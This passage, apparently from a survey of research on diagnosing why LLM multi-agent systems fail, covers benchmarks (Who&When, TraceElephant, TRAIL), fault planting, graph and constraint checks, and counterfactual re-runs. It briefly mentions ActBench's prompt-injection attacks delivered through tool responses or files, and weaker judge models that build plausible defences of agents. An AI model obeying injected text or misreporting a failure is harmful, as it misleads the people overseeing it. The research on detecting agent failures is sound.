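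Binary search splits the trace in two, asks the model which half contains the decisive step, and repeats with that half until one step remains. Programmers use the same method to find the version that introduced a bug, which works well because they can test each version. The model has no such test, so the search depends on its judgement. The search can't recover from a wrong answer, so if each of five answers has an independent 80% chance of being right, all five are right only 33% of the time. Splitting the trace can also separate evidence that makes sense only together, such as the outdated price at step 2 and the approval at step 4.

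The costs for a run of 30 steps are as follows, if each step-by-step call repeats all earlier steps and each binary-search call contains only the remaining range:

| Procedure | Calls to the model | Steps of text that the model reads in total |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 1 | 30 |
| Step by step | Up to 30 | Up to 465 |
| Binary search | 5 | About 60 |

### The first benchmark with step labels

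Who&When gave researchers a common test for these procedures. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 agent systems (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026, *Who&When Pro*). An algorithm assembled the systems behind 126 of the runs, and people designed the systems behind the other 58. Each run is labelled with the responsible component, the decisive step and a description of the cause in ordinary language.

The best results were 53.5% for naming the component and 14.2% for naming the step. The models that produced these figures included OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which newer models have long since replaced.

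Even in 2025, the step score of 14.2% may not have been far above chance. Chen and colleagues count an average of 15.7 model calls per run. A random guess would find the right call about 6% of the time in a run of that length and 20% of the time in a run with five calls, so short runs raise the chance level for the whole set above 6%. This is only a rough guide, because the log entries do not correspond exactly to model calls.

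Some of the difficulty comes from the logs, because Who&When records what each component wrote but not the full input it received. Chen and colleagues judge that in at least 21% of the 184 cases, a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from such logs. They were introducing a competing benchmark, so they had an interest in finding fault with Who&When, but they do illustrate the problem with an example. They re-ran the original system to restore the missing inputs of one run, and the cause of failure, which had been ambiguous, became largely clear.

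### Failures with complete traces

For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues placed a program between each agent system and its language model. The program logged every request and response, including the instructions and history that the model received, and captured tool calls where it could observe them. They ran three systems 380 times and kept the 220 failed runs:

- Captain-Agent, which assembles a team of agents for each task, contributed 85 failures on questions that require research and the use of tools.
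- Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed set of specialists, contributed 91 failures on questions from the same two sources.
- SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software, contributed 44 failures. Here the labels refer to functions such as planning and tool use.

The main experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as the diagnoser. Besides the three prompting procedures, the researchers tested an agent as diagnoser, which could list the outputs of all steps, open the full input and output of any step and submit an answer. In one variant, it could also re-run the system from a suspected step. The table gives the percentage of correct attributions, averaged over the three systems. "With reference" means that the diagnoser was given the correct answer to the task or the results of the software tests.

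| Diagnoser | Component, with reference | Step, with reference | Component, without | Step, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 62.2 | 28.1 | 58.0 | 22.7 |
| Step by step | 60.9 | 16.7 | 54.0 | 12.5 |
| Binary search | 38.9 | 12.9 | 37.4 | 9.1 |
| Agent that looks up steps | 65.9 | 30.3 | 59.1 | 26.1 |
| The same agent with re-runs | 66.7 | 33.3 | 60.6 | 27.6 |

On Who&When, the step-by-step procedure had been the best at locating the step. Chen and colleagues suggest that it fell behind here because their traces are longer, so the later prompts are too long for the model to use effectively.

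They then withheld parts of the trace from the agent that looks up steps. Its step accuracy fell from 0.30 to 0.23 without the metadata, which describe the system's design and configuration, and to 0.19 without the inputs. Without either, it fell to 0.17, and component accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.54. The paper's headline 76% improvement is the rise in step accuracy from 0.17 to 0.30 with complete traces, or about 13 more correct steps per 100 runs.

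The inputs matter because the order of the outputs does not show what each component received. In the purchase, a record of the checker's input would show whether it skipped the comparison because the instruction was missing, in which case the developer has to repair the harness, or because the model ignored the instruction.

Even with complete traces, the diagnoser missed more than two thirds of the decisive steps. In Magentic-One, accuracy was 8% for decisive steps early in the run, 19% in the middle and 52% near the end. An early mistake, such as a badly divided task, may have no visible effect until much later. The labels for this system are heavily concentrated in the early steps, where diagnosis is hardest.

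Re-running the system raised step accuracy only slightly, from 30.3% to 33.3%, or six more correct answers in 220 runs (two in each system). The diagnoser names up to three suspect steps and predicts what each would have produced without the mistake. It then replays the run to a suspect step, changes the input there to steer the component away from the mistake, and watches the next three steps. Chen and colleagues do not continue to the end of the task because they found that many systems fail for reasons that one correction cannot fix. The check therefore shows only whether local behaviour improves, which is less than the correction rule requires. The gain in accuracy also gives little indication of how often an unaltered re-run would have behaved like the original.

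*Verifying the Verifiers* also finds that being able to run code helps some models more than others. It compares how well three models judge whether a failed benchmark run is the agent's fault or the result of a defective task, when they can read the text only, inspect files, or run code in a sandbox. The best combination, GPT-5.2 Codex with a sandbox, agreed with human judges at κ = 0.833, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Other models benefited less from the sandbox. The weaker ones tended to blame the task, constructing plausible defences of the agent instead of finding the cause.

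The failures in TraceElephant occurred naturally, so the labels also show where these systems tend to go wrong. Components that browse the web, edit code or otherwise interact with the outside world account for about half of the failures, and orchestrators and planners account for 18–29%. Planted faults can't show these proportions, because researchers choose where to put them.

### Disagreement among annotators

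Three people experienced in building multi-agent systems labelled the TraceElephant runs. They first worked independently and marked the cases they were unsure of. They then discussed those cases until all three agreed, and reviewed samples of one another's labels. Chen and colleagues measured agreement on the independent labels with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. The paper says the runs were distributed evenly among the three annotators but does not state how many received more than one independent label, so it is unclear how many runs these coefficients cover.

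The final labels are unanimous, but annotators can agree after discussion even when the ambiguity that divided them remains. If two careful experts would choose different steps, a benchmark may mark a sound diagnosis as wrong. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) points out that the reference answer in Who&When and several similar collections is a judgement, and asks what that judgement measures.

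Some of the disagreement comes from asking for a single step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that one failure often has several defensible answers, and its benchmark keeps the annotators' different attributions and their reasons. In the purchase example, a diagnoser could then receive credit for step 2 or step 4 if its explanation is sound.

Annotators for *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) instead mark every step that contributed to the failure. This avoids the choice between the searcher and the checker but creates other borderline cases. An agent that tries several search phrases before one works has not necessarily made a mistake, so the annotators do not count individual failed searches. They also exclude runs that failed only because a service timed out, since the responsible step is easy to find. This makes the benchmark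 harder than ordinary operation, which includes such easy cases.

### Types of failure and runs with several errors

MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, classifies complete traces. It has 14 failure modes, which range, according to Zhang and colleagues, from disobeying the task to acting against an agent's own reasoning. They report 200 manually annotated runs, whereas *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports more than 1,600 traces. The two figures probably refer to different editions or different parts of the collection. According to the 2026 survey, MAST shows that poor coordination and flawed system design do as much harm as individual models' errors.

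Labels for whole traces can show that checks often fail in a system, which helps a developer decide what to redesign. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* points out that such labels can't be used to test whether a diagnoser found the right step. For example, the purchase could be labelled as inadequate checking without any mention of step 4.

TRAIL tests whether a model can find and classify all the errors in a trace. According to *CatchBench* (2026), it contains 148 traces in which people marked 841 errors, an average of 5.7 per trace. The traces come from research questions and software repairs. TRAIL scores a diagnoser in three ways. Category F1 measures how well it recognises the types of error, combining the share of reported types that are correct with the share of actual types reported. Location accuracy measures whether it finds the right places in the trace, and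 joint accuracy requires the right type in the right place.

Joint accuracy reveals when a diagnoser correctly reports a retrieval error somewhere in the run but points to the wrong tool call. In the purchase example, a full answer would identify both the outdated price and the missing comparison. A developer repairing the system needs to know about both, whichever is considered decisive. However, finding all six errors in a trace does not establish which of them affected the outcome.

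Expert labelling also takes a lot of work, so these collections are small. AgentErrorBench has 200 failed runs, and the collection behind AgentRx, a method that checks runs against constraints, has 170. A benchmark of that size is enough to show that diagnosers perform poorly, but it is too small to measure slight differences between good ones and provides little training data.

### Corrections and planted faults

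Zhang and colleagues automated the labelling with runs from six multi-agent systems on six sets of tasks. They used different methods for failed and successful runs.

A language model acting as the analyser receives the trace of a failed run, any error messages and the correct solution to the task. It proposes a corrected action for the first step, and the system reruns everything after that step. If the run still fails, the analyser moves on to the next step. The first correction that leads to success determines the label. This method applies the correction rule directly but requires up to one new continuation per step.

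The search is less reliable when agents are unpredictable. Suppose that any continuation of a failed run has a one-in-five chance of succeeding by luck, and that the decisive error is at step 6. The analyser first tries the five earlier steps, which contain no error. The chance that at least one of those continuations succeeds by luck is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and the label would then fall on one of those steps. Luck can only move the label earlier in this example, so labels made this way may place failures too early unless the researchers repeat the continuations.

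To plant a fault in a successful run, a program picks steps at random and corrupts the action at one of them, and the system continues from there. If the run now fails, the program labels the corrupted step as the fault. If it still succeeds, the program tries another of the chosen steps. The two methods together produced more than 2,000 labelled runs.

Liu and colleagues planted faults on a larger scale in *Who&When Pro* (July 2026), which contains 12,326 failed runs based on 26 existing benchmarks, including tasks with images and video. *ReCast* (2026) counts 15 agent frameworks and 18 types of error among these runs, from misperception and faulty planning to poor coordination. Each run has labels for the component, the step and the type of error.

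The researchers start from a recorded successful run. Suppose the purchasing agent found the current price and placed a correct order. To plant a fault at step 3, the researchers would replay steps 1 and 2 exactly as recorded, then make the buyer write €43 instead of €34. The system would run live from step 4 onwards. If the checker noticed the wrong price and sent the draft back, the run would succeed and they would discard it. If the order went out at €43, they would keep the run and label step 3 as the fault.

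Regenerating the run from the start would make the label less reliable because earlier steps could change. Han froze runs instead of restarting them for the same reason. If the searcher fetched an outdated price before the buyer reached the planted fault, the run would contain two faults, but the label would identify only the later one. Exact replay prevents this because everything before the planted fault comes from a run that succeeded.

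Planting a fault does not control what happens afterwards, so the run may still fail for an unrelated reason. Suppose that half of the planted faults are fatal, half are harmless, and a healthy continuation fails one time in five. Of 100 runs with planted faults, 50 would fail because of the fault and 10 would fail for other reasons. All 60 would be labelled as failures caused by the planted fault, and one in six of those labels would be wrong. A single failed continuation cannot show whether the fault was the cause, but comparing several continuations with the fault to several without it would.

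The label also depends on the definition of the decisive step. When the buyer writes €43 and the checker approves it, the decisive step is the buyer's step 3 under the correction rule, which matches the label, but the checker's step 4 under the inevitability rule. Planting a fault establishes where the trouble began, but not which component should have prevented the failure.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

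The way researchers plant a fault can itself alter the trace. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) added instructions to an agent's prompt that told it to make a particular kind of error from MAST's list. An agent that obeys such an instruction may write differently from one that makes the same error by accident. A benchmark built this way must also keep the instruction from the diagnoser by hiding or editing part of the agent's real input, and agents' inputs were the most useful part of the trace in TraceElephant.

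The two kinds of data also differ in where the errors occur. In Who&When, decisive errors tend to come early, whereas a program that chooses steps at random spreads its faults across the run. A diagnoser can exploit either pattern without understanding the failure. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* therefore made versions of its planted sets in which the errors cluster in the first, middle or last third of the run.

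*Aegis* provides a more direct comparison. *Aegis* (2025) generates errors in multi-agent systems automatically and asks a diagnoser for the responsible component and the type of error, but not for the step. It tested models trained on these generated errors on its own benchmark and on Who&When. All scores in the table are percentages that pool the predictions from all runs:

| Diagnoser | Planted errors: component | Planted errors: type | Planted errors: both | Who&When: component | Who&When: type | Who&When: both |
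|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 6.65 | 15.19 | 0.46 | 2.28 | 11.16 | 0.00 |
| Trained on labelled examples | 92.84 | 32.73 | 19.63 | 59.26 | 13.22 | 5.69 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 59.57 | 25.24 | 8.13 | 65.84 | 5.62 | 3.53 |

The model trained on labelled examples named the component correctly almost every time on planted errors, but much less often on Who&When, where it identified the type of error barely better than guessing. The model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of providing examples to imitate, named components slightly more accurately on Who&When than on planted errors. Some of what a diagnoser learns from planted errors carries over to other failures, but a high score on planted errors is a poor guide to how much. The figures for error types need particular caution because Who&When describes causes in free text,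 which someone had to translate into types.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a diagnoser, AgenTracer-8B, on their automatic labels. It is a small model based on Qwen3-8B, trained with rewards for naming the right component and the right step. They report that it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by up to 18.18% on Who&When, and that its feedback improved the results of existing agent systems by 4.8–14.2%. Chen and colleagues wanted to include it in their comparison but found no runnable implementation, and their own reproduction fell short of the published performance. The claim that a small specialised model outperforms large general ones on this task therefore needs independent confirmation.

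Another risk of training on thousands of planted runs is that a model can recognise a test task from its training set and pick out what differs from the version it has already seen. *ReCast* avoids this by keeping all runs of a task in the same set when it divides the 6,257 text-only runs of *Who&When Pro* into 5,006 for training and 1,251 for testing.

### Scores by model and kind of run

Scores depend on the diagnosing model as well as the kind of run. When Chen and colleagues compared models as diagnosers on TraceElephant, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o did relatively well, and the smaller Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B did worse. All five date from 2025 or earlier. The best step accuracy in the main experiments, 33.3%, is more than twice the 14.2% on Who&When, but the difference does not measure progress between models, because the runs, logs and diagnosers' tools also differ.

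*CoEvo-RSI* (2026), by contrast, reports that attribution is nearly saturated on the single-agent runs of *Who&When Pro*. It leaves those runs out and tests its diagnosers on the 1,750 text-only runs with several agents. These are just over a quarter of the 6,257 text-only runs that *ReCast* counts, so the easy cases seem to make up most of the text portion. Single-agent runs are easier because the diagnoser only has to find the faulty step, not the responsible agent. The corrupted action may also stand out from the otherwise successful run. Near-perfect scores could therefore mean that models have become good at diagnosis or that the planted faults are conspicuous. Testing the same models on natural failures of single agents would help to separate the two explanations.

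Who&When, TraceElephant and *Who&When Pro* contain only failed runs, and the procedure for planting faults discards every run in which the agents recovered. The benchmarks therefore don't test whether a diagnoser can tell a failed run from a healthy one, and a diagnoser could score well on all three and still blame a component in every healthy run.

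## Diagnosis from the structure of a run

Most diagnosers in the previous section read a trace as one long text. Another approach first converts the trace into a structure, such as a graph of its steps or a list of rules that each step must satisfy, and looks for the fault there. A program can check some properties of this structure without a language model. The structure also shows which earlier steps could have affected a wrong result.

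### From a log to a graph

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them. In a graph of a run, each step is a node, and so is each outside item that a step reads or changes, such as a file or a database row. Three kinds of edge matter for diagnosis:

- An order edge leads from one step to the next.
- A data edge leads from a step or an outside item to a later step that used it.
- A delegation edge leads from the component that assigns work to the component that carries it out.

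In the keyboard purchase, order edges connect steps 1 to 5 in a line. Delegation edges lead from the planner's step to the steps of the searcher, the buyer and the checker. Data edges lead from the old price list to step 2, from step 2 to the draft at step 3, and from the draft to both the approval at step 4 and the order at step 5. Another data edge leads from the approval to the order. The supplier's page is a node with no edges, because no component opened it.

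An investigator can start from the wrong price on the order and follow the data edges back through the draft and the searcher's result to the old price list. The checker's lapse appears as a missing edge, because the graph of a correct run would have one from the supplier's page to step 4. A program can find the missing edge only if someone has turned the checker's instruction into a rule.

*GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) separates an execution layer from a dependency layer. The execution layer covers which components acted and in what order, and the trace records this directly. The dependency layer covers which earlier results or stored data each step relied on, and no trace records this explicitly. Zhao therefore grades each dependency edge by how it is known. An edge is "observed" if the trace shows the access, as when a step edits a named file, and "declared" if developers added logging that records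 it. An edge is "inferred" if it rests on an assumption. The weakest such assumption is that each step used every earlier step.

Even observed edges require a rule for drawing them. In τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers, the trace shows what an agent read from the database but not which of those reads it used for a later change. Zhao therefore links each change to all earlier reads. For runs that edit files or browse the web, Zhao links each access only to the most recent earlier access to the same item. The same run can have a dense or a sparse graph, depending on the rule.

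### Constraints checked step by step

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) diagnoses failed runs by checking each step against constraints, which are statements that should hold at that step. The method takes a failed run, the tool descriptions and, if there is one, the policy the agent should follow. It converts the run's log to a common format, and a language model then writes the constraints. The model bases some on the tool descriptions and the policy, and these apply throughout the run. It derives others from the task and the steps so far, so they can refer to earlier results.

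Each constraint C has a guard G, which determines whether it applies to step k, and an assertion Φ, which the step either satisfies or violates:

Eval_C(k) = skip, if G_C(k) = 0

Eval_C(k) = (Φ_C(k), e), if G_C(k) = 1

The letter e stands for the evidence behind the verdict. A program collects all violations in a log, with the step and the evidence for each. In the paper's example, a shopping assistant reports 11 available T-shirt options. A constraint counts the options in the tool's response, and the log records that the two numbers differ.

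For the purchase, a constraint could require the checker to open the supplier's page before approving a draft. It would apply only at step 4, where it would be violated. A second constraint could require the price in the draft to match the searcher's result, and it would be satisfied because both are €28. The log would therefore include the checker's lapse but not the outdated price, because nothing else in the trace contradicts that price.

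Finally, a language model acting as judge receives the run, the violation log and, in some variants, a checklist of questions about nine types of failure. It identifies the critical step and the type of failure, and may disregard a violation that the context explains. Barke and colleagues define the critical step as the earliest failure in the causal chain from which the agent does not recover. In one run from Who&When, the original label is step 3, where a browsing component could not open some documents. The orchestrator recovered by giving the work to a file-handling component, so the critical step under this definition is step 33, where that component tried to read a nonexistent file.

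They tested the method on 170 failed runs from four sources. Flash is a system that troubleshoots cloud services, and the mixed runs come from MAST and Who&When. The table shows how often GPT-5, as judge, named exactly the right step:

| Source of the runs | Runs | Judge alone (%) | Judge with violations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, retail tasks | 39 | 29.9 | 42.7 |
| Flash | 42 | 80.2 | 81.7 |
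| Magentic-One | 44 | 32.6 | 34.1 |
| Mixed | 45 | 51.9 | 61.5 |

Over all four sources, the violation log adds about 11 correct answers in 170 runs. The paper's headline average improvement of 75% is measured against a weaker baseline, the Who&When procedure adapted to the new definition. On the τ-bench runs, that procedure found 18.8% of the critical steps, so nearly half of the improvement there comes from the new judge and its prompt, without any constraints. The comparison also uses the best variant for each source, chosen using the same runs it was scored on. For Flash, that variant had the checklist but no violation log.

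The method needs no training on failed runs. To test the failure types, the researchers fixed the categories before labelling the 45 mixed runs. When the model wrote all the constraints at once from the complete run, accuracy on the mixed runs fell to 47.4%, below the judge alone. This cheaper variant cost about $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone.

A violation can also mislead the judge. In one Flash run, a query failed because the service was unreachable, but most of the logged violations concerned how the agent had written the query. In a Magentic-One run, the orchestrator treated a PDF as downloaded when it was not. The judge attributed the failure to a content-policy block at step 51, which was a real problem but a late consequence of the first mistake.

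### Patterns of faulty collaboration

*DIG to Heal* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines only how agents pass work to one another, whereas constraints concern what a step contains. It studies teams of agents without fixed roles, in which any agent can divide a task, solve part of it or forward it.

Their Dynamic Interaction Graph (DIG) has two kinds of node. One represents a period in which an agent is active, and the other an event, such as a message or a piece of work. Edges lead from an active agent to the events it produces, and from an event to the agent it activates. A label on each delivery records whether the agent used the event, postponed it, forwarded it or discarded it. Before delivering a new event, a program checks the graph for seven patterns and can attempt a repair:

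| Pattern | What the program detects | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Early termination | An agent submits the final answer while work remains | Return the submission with a note about the remaining work |
| Missing termination | All work is finished, but no agent submits an answer | Add a note that the work is finished |
| Orphaned event | An event has no recipient for too long | Return it to the agent that produced it |
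| Deadlock | Work remains, but no agent acts | Send a message to all agents |
| Excessive rerouting | Agents keep forwarding an event without using it | Add a note about the forwarding |
| Cross-lineage aggregation | One agent receives events with no common origin | Add the origin of each event |
| Repeated subproblem solving | Several agents solve the same piece of work | Add a note about the possible repetition |

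These rules apply to any task, but they cannot detect an error that leaves the interactions unchanged. In the purchase, each component acts on what it receives and the run ends once, so none of the seven patterns occurs. The graph would be the same if €28 were the current price. Yang and colleagues prove that their graph is enough for any diagnosis that gives the same answer for all runs with the same graph. That condition excludes the purchase, since a correct diagnosis would have to distinguish two runs with the same graph. The theorem therefore doesn't show how many failures one can diagnose from interactions alone.

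The researchers compared teams with and without repairs on two constructed tasks, running each setting ten times. In one task, agents divide a counting job into independent parts. In the other, they must finish each stage before starting the next. The error score adds the share of work left undone to the share done in excess. For six equally capable agents with a counting load of 6,000 units, repairs reduced the mean error from 0.100 to 0.017. With twice the load, repairs reduced it only from 0.850 to 0.775. On the staged task with equally capable agents, repairs reduced it from 0.50 to 0.28.

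The first of these reductions, 83%, is uncertain. The standard deviation without repairs was 0.249, so one or two bad runs out of ten could account for most of the difference. Repairs also did not help in one setting, where the error was zero without them and 0.001 with them.

The number of detected failures rose in every setting, for example from 2.6 to 9.1 per run with four equal agents and a load of 8,000. Yang and colleagues explain that the repairs keep a team working when it would otherwise submit an incomplete answer, so it has time to produce more patterns. A count of detected patterns is therefore a poor measure of how well a team works. The experiment also tests detection and repair together, so it does not show how many of the flagged patterns were real errors. For instance, two agents solving the same problem may be checking each other. Yang and colleagues drew the patterns from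 failures in their own experiments and did not test them on a held-out kind of task.

### What dependency edges add

Zhao tested whether dependency edges help predict that a run will fail. Predicting failure is simpler than locating the fault, but the data include successful runs, which the attribution benchmarks lack. The six collections contain 3,114 runs in which agents use tools, repair software or browse the web.

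Long runs may fail more or less often than short ones, so the baseline predicts failure from four counts: steps, tool calls, decisions and agents. Zhao then adds four features of the dependency layer:

- the number of edges per step;
- the length of the longest chain of dependencies relative to the run;
- the largest share of the run that relies on one step;
- the largest share of the run on which one step relies.

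The score is the probability that the model ranks a random failed run above a random successful one, so 0.5 is chance. As a control, Zhao rewired the edges so that each step depended on the same number of earlier steps, but on different ones.

| Collection | Run size alone | With recovered edges | With rewired edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench | 0.619 | 0.665 | 0.654 |
| SWE-agent | 0.628 | 0.713 | 0.710 |
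| SWE-Gym | 0.663 | 0.804 | 0.811 |
| OpenHands | 0.698 | 0.695 | 0.693 |
| tau2-bench | 0.722 | 0.706 | 0.713 |
| Web browsing | 0.765 | 0.756 | 0.761 |

The recovered edges improve the prediction in three collections, but rewired edges do almost as well or better. Zhao had registered in advance the hypothesis that recovered edges would do better than rewired ones, but after correction for multiple tests, they did not clearly do so in any collection. The improvement therefore can't be credited to knowing which step relied on which. The test has limited ability to detect such an effect, because rewiring leaves two of the four features unchanged.

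An inferred layer can be even more misleading. If every step in a run of n steps depends on all earlier ones, there are n(n − 1)/2 edges and the longest chain has n − 1 edges, so both numbers depend only on the length of the run. Yet adding this layer on SWE-Gym raised the score to 0.828, above the 0.804 for the recovered edges, because it gave the simple prediction model another way to use the length. The layer added no information about what the steps relied on.

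Generic graph neural networks can have the same problem. They compute a description of each node from its own features and those of its neighbours. If the edges do not carry their grades, an assumed dependency has the same effect as an observed one. Zhao tried three standard networks, which matched the simple model within a collection but did worse on collections left out of training. On the web runs, the full-history layer misled both a network that ignored edge types and the simple model, whose score fell to 0.287. Giving the network the grade of each edge might help, but Zhao has not tested a graph with mixed grades.

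The tests on held-out collections give the dependency layer some support. When Zhao trained the simple model on five collections and tested it on the sixth, the dependency features alone scored between 0.563 and 0.663, while run size alone fell below chance on two collections. However, the training data still included related collections. When Zhao removed all the software collections from training, the score on SWE-Gym for run size and dependencies together fell from 0.590 to 0.343, so what the model had learned from other kinds of task did not carry over to SWE-Gym.

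### From diagnosis to another attempt

*AgentTether* (Chenyu Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph to decide what advice to give an agent before it retries a failed task. It divides the trace into units, each containing what the agent observed, its written reasoning, its action and the result. Edges connect consecutive units, as well as units that share an item such as an identifier or an error message.

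Two detectors then look for unusual parts of the graph. One is a neural network trained on 21,143 successful runs to reconstruct missing parts of a graph, and it flags units it reconstructs poorly. The other flags units that differ from the rest of the same run. A language model, the analyst, receives the flagged units and their surroundings. It works backwards along the dependency edges and gives a cause, a turning point and ways to avoid the mistake.

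The program places this advice at the start of the next attempt, and a memory records which problems earlier attempts have fixed. The program can also intervene during an attempt, for example by adding a reminder to a tool's result when the agent repeats a call or omits a required action. The researchers added these interventions because agents gradually stopped following the advice. In 173 attempts with advice alone, 71% of agents were still following all of it at the fifth tool call, and fewer than half were doing so from about the thirteenth call onward.

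The main test used Qwen3.7-max on 261 τ-bench tasks. The agent failed 123 of them at first, and each method then had up to three further attempts. The table gives the number of tasks solved:

| Method | Retail (26) | Airline (14) | Banking (83) | All (123) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry without advice | 23 | 8 | 22 | 53 |
| Retry with the evaluator's feedback | 22 | 9 | 17 | 48 |
| Retry after the agent's own reflection | 23 | 10 | 22 | 55 |
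| AgentTether's advice | 24 | 11 | 39 | 74 |
| Advice and interventions | 25 | 11 | 49 | 85 |

Retrying without advice solved 53 tasks, so the full method's gain over retrying is 32 tasks, almost all in banking. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, the method solved 56 of 86 initially failed banking tasks, compared with 15 for retrying without advice. The method used different models as agent and analyst, whereas in the reflection baseline the agent analysed its own run. Part of the method's advantage over reflection may therefore come from the analyst model rather than the graph.

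Interventions can also cause tasks to fail. In banking, 13 tasks succeeded only with interventions and 3 succeeded only without them. The program intervened an average of 29.3 times per task in those 3, compared with 11.3 times in the 13 that benefited. Repeated warnings around a required action can lead an agent to make a new plan instead of carrying out the action.

The evidence for accurate localisation is weaker than the evidence for repair. For 78 banking failures, Zhao and colleagues used the first required action that the agent got wrong as the reference. The flagged parts of the graph included this action in 56 failures (71.8%), but that figure is hard to judge without knowing how much of each run the flagged parts covered. The single most suspicious unit was a median of 5.5 units away from the reference, compared with 6.0 for a shortcut based on recency and 10.0 for choosing the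 area with the most errors. Still, the number of solved tasks fell from 85 to 57 without the trained detector. Advice about roughly the right part of a run may be enough for another attempt to succeed.

The detector's training data contain no τ-bench runs, and the researchers used the same settings for all three domains. But the benchmark determined which runs had failed, and each series of attempts ended when one succeeded. In the purchase, nothing shows whether a run has failed until the invoice arrives, and by then a second attempt would place a second order. The experiment also does not measure the rate of unnecessary interventions on healthy runs, because it includes only tasks that had already failed.

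### Fixed checks and model judgements

A deterministic check always gives the same result for the same record. Whether the price in a draft equals the price in a tool's response is such a check. Whether an agent misunderstood its instructions usually requires a language model's judgement, which can change from one call to the next. These methods divide the work as follows:

| Method | Fixed rules | Judgements and predictions by models |
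|---|---|---|
| AgentRx | Comparing values, formats and membership in a list | Writing constraints, checking those about meaning, naming the critical step |
| DIG | Detecting all seven patterns | None in detection, though the agents must respond to the repairs |
| GRADE | Recovering observed edges and computing their features | Predicting failure |
| AgentTether | Linking units and detecting repeated calls | Finding unusual units, explaining the cause, confirming some departures from the task |

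A deterministic check can still be wrong. In AgentRx, a language model writes the constraints, so a program may consistently enforce a requirement that never existed. In DIG, someone has to decide how long an agent may be inactive before the program reports a deadlock. But a developer can read a fixed rule, test it and correct it once. Its verdicts are also more stable than a language model's, as in Han's test on Co-STORM.

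*AgentFixer* (2026) combines fifteen failure detectors with two root-cause modules. Each module uses the log and the detectors' results to report a cause, the agents affected, the severity and a recommended repair. In one example, a module reported that two agents could not add up the prices in a shopping cart because they lacked the necessary tools, and the researchers found the failed step when they checked the log. In another, the cause was a field named "applications" where the required format was "available_apps". A program can confirm the wrong field name by comparing it with the format, but to confirm the missing tools, an investigator needs to know which tools the agents had been offered. The examples do not show how often such reports are correct.

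*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) relies more on a model's judgement. Its system, AgentScope, turns a run into a structured description of the agent's behaviour. A language model then checks this description against "neural invariants", properties the behaviour should have, and identifies the step and type of failure. The invariants can include rules that are hard to write as code, such as that an agent must verify a doubtful source, but two checks of the same rule may give different results. The paper reports significantly better localisation and attribution than earlier methods on Who&When and on AgentErrata, a collection the paper's authors created.

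### Influence and cause

The main objection to diagnosis from graphs is that an edge shows what could have influenced a step, not what caused the failure. Yue Zhao accepts this limit, noting that an observed edge records shared access to an item and does not prove that one step relied on another. Suppose the buyer read both the price and a delivery address before writing the draft. Both have edges to the order, and we cannot tell from the edges alone which of them made it wrong. The buyer may even have copied €28 from an old order in its memory, and a rule that matches values would still draw an edge from the searcher's result.

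The usual reply is that edges only need to narrow down the candidates. If the purchase were part of a 60-step run that also booked a courier and updated an inventory, perhaps six steps would lead to the order through data edges. An investigator would then test six steps instead of 60. Software engineers have used the same idea since the 1980s in program slicing, which selects the parts of a program that can affect a given result.

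This reply holds only if the cause remains among the candidates. A loose rule for drawing edges keeps the cause but may exclude almost nothing, and with full history every earlier step remains a candidate. A strict rule narrows the search more but can lose the cause, for instance when an agent paraphrases information before acting on it, so that no identifier matches. In AgentTether's test, the flagged parts missed the reference action in 22 of 78 runs. Omissions are also difficult to find, because no existing edge leads to a comparison that never took place, and only a rule that requires the comparison can expose its absence.

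Recovered edges also have to narrow the search for the fault better than arbitrary edges would. Yue Zhao's test with rewired graphs does not settle this, because it measured how well the failure of whole runs could be predicted. A direct test would give a diagnoser the recovered edges for some runs and rewired edges for others, and compare how often it finds the fault. Zhao describes a related system, EDGE, that separates edges inferred from observation and edges confirmed by intervention. It compares the graph of confirmed edges with a random graph that has the same number of edges. Confirming an edge requires changing the earlier step, continuing the run from there and seeing whether the later step changes.

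## Experiments that re-run an agent from the middle

To test whether an earlier step affected a later one, an investigator can restore the run to the earlier step, change something there and let the agent continue. *Who&When Pro*, which plants faults, and Han's tests of diagnostic contracts both use this technique to create failures with a known cause. It can also help find the cause of a failure that has already happened, if the restored run still resembles the original.

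### Why a transcript alone cannot identify a cause

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (November 2026) that labelling a finished transcript cannot show whether something caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it. They point out that poor verification is also frequent in successful runs in the data behind MAST, the taxonomy of multi-agent failures, so a skipped check in a failed run is weak evidence that it caused the failure.

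They ran into the problem themselves with ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs, many of which contain attacks. The harmful text reaches the agent either through a service's response or through local material such as files and memory. Service responses carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but they also carried the attack in 84.6% of the labelled tasks, so the first figure doesn't show that they are more dangerous. After adjustment for the type of harmful behaviour and the method of attack, the odds ratio was 1.15, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The data are therefore compatible with either route being the more dangerous one.

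Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who attributes a failure to something in an agent's history should test the claim by re-running the agent. The investigator restores the run to an intermediate state, changes only the part of the history blamed for the failure, and lets the same agent continue. For comparison, the investigator also lets it continue from that state with the original history. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would also accept a less demanding method of attribution if someone has validated it against such experiments.

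They distinguish four ways of altering the history. The examples assume that an investigator has restored the keyboard purchase to the moment before the checker acts at step 4:

| Alteration | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Healed history | Errors are corrected in place | The history shows €34 in the searcher's result and in the draft |
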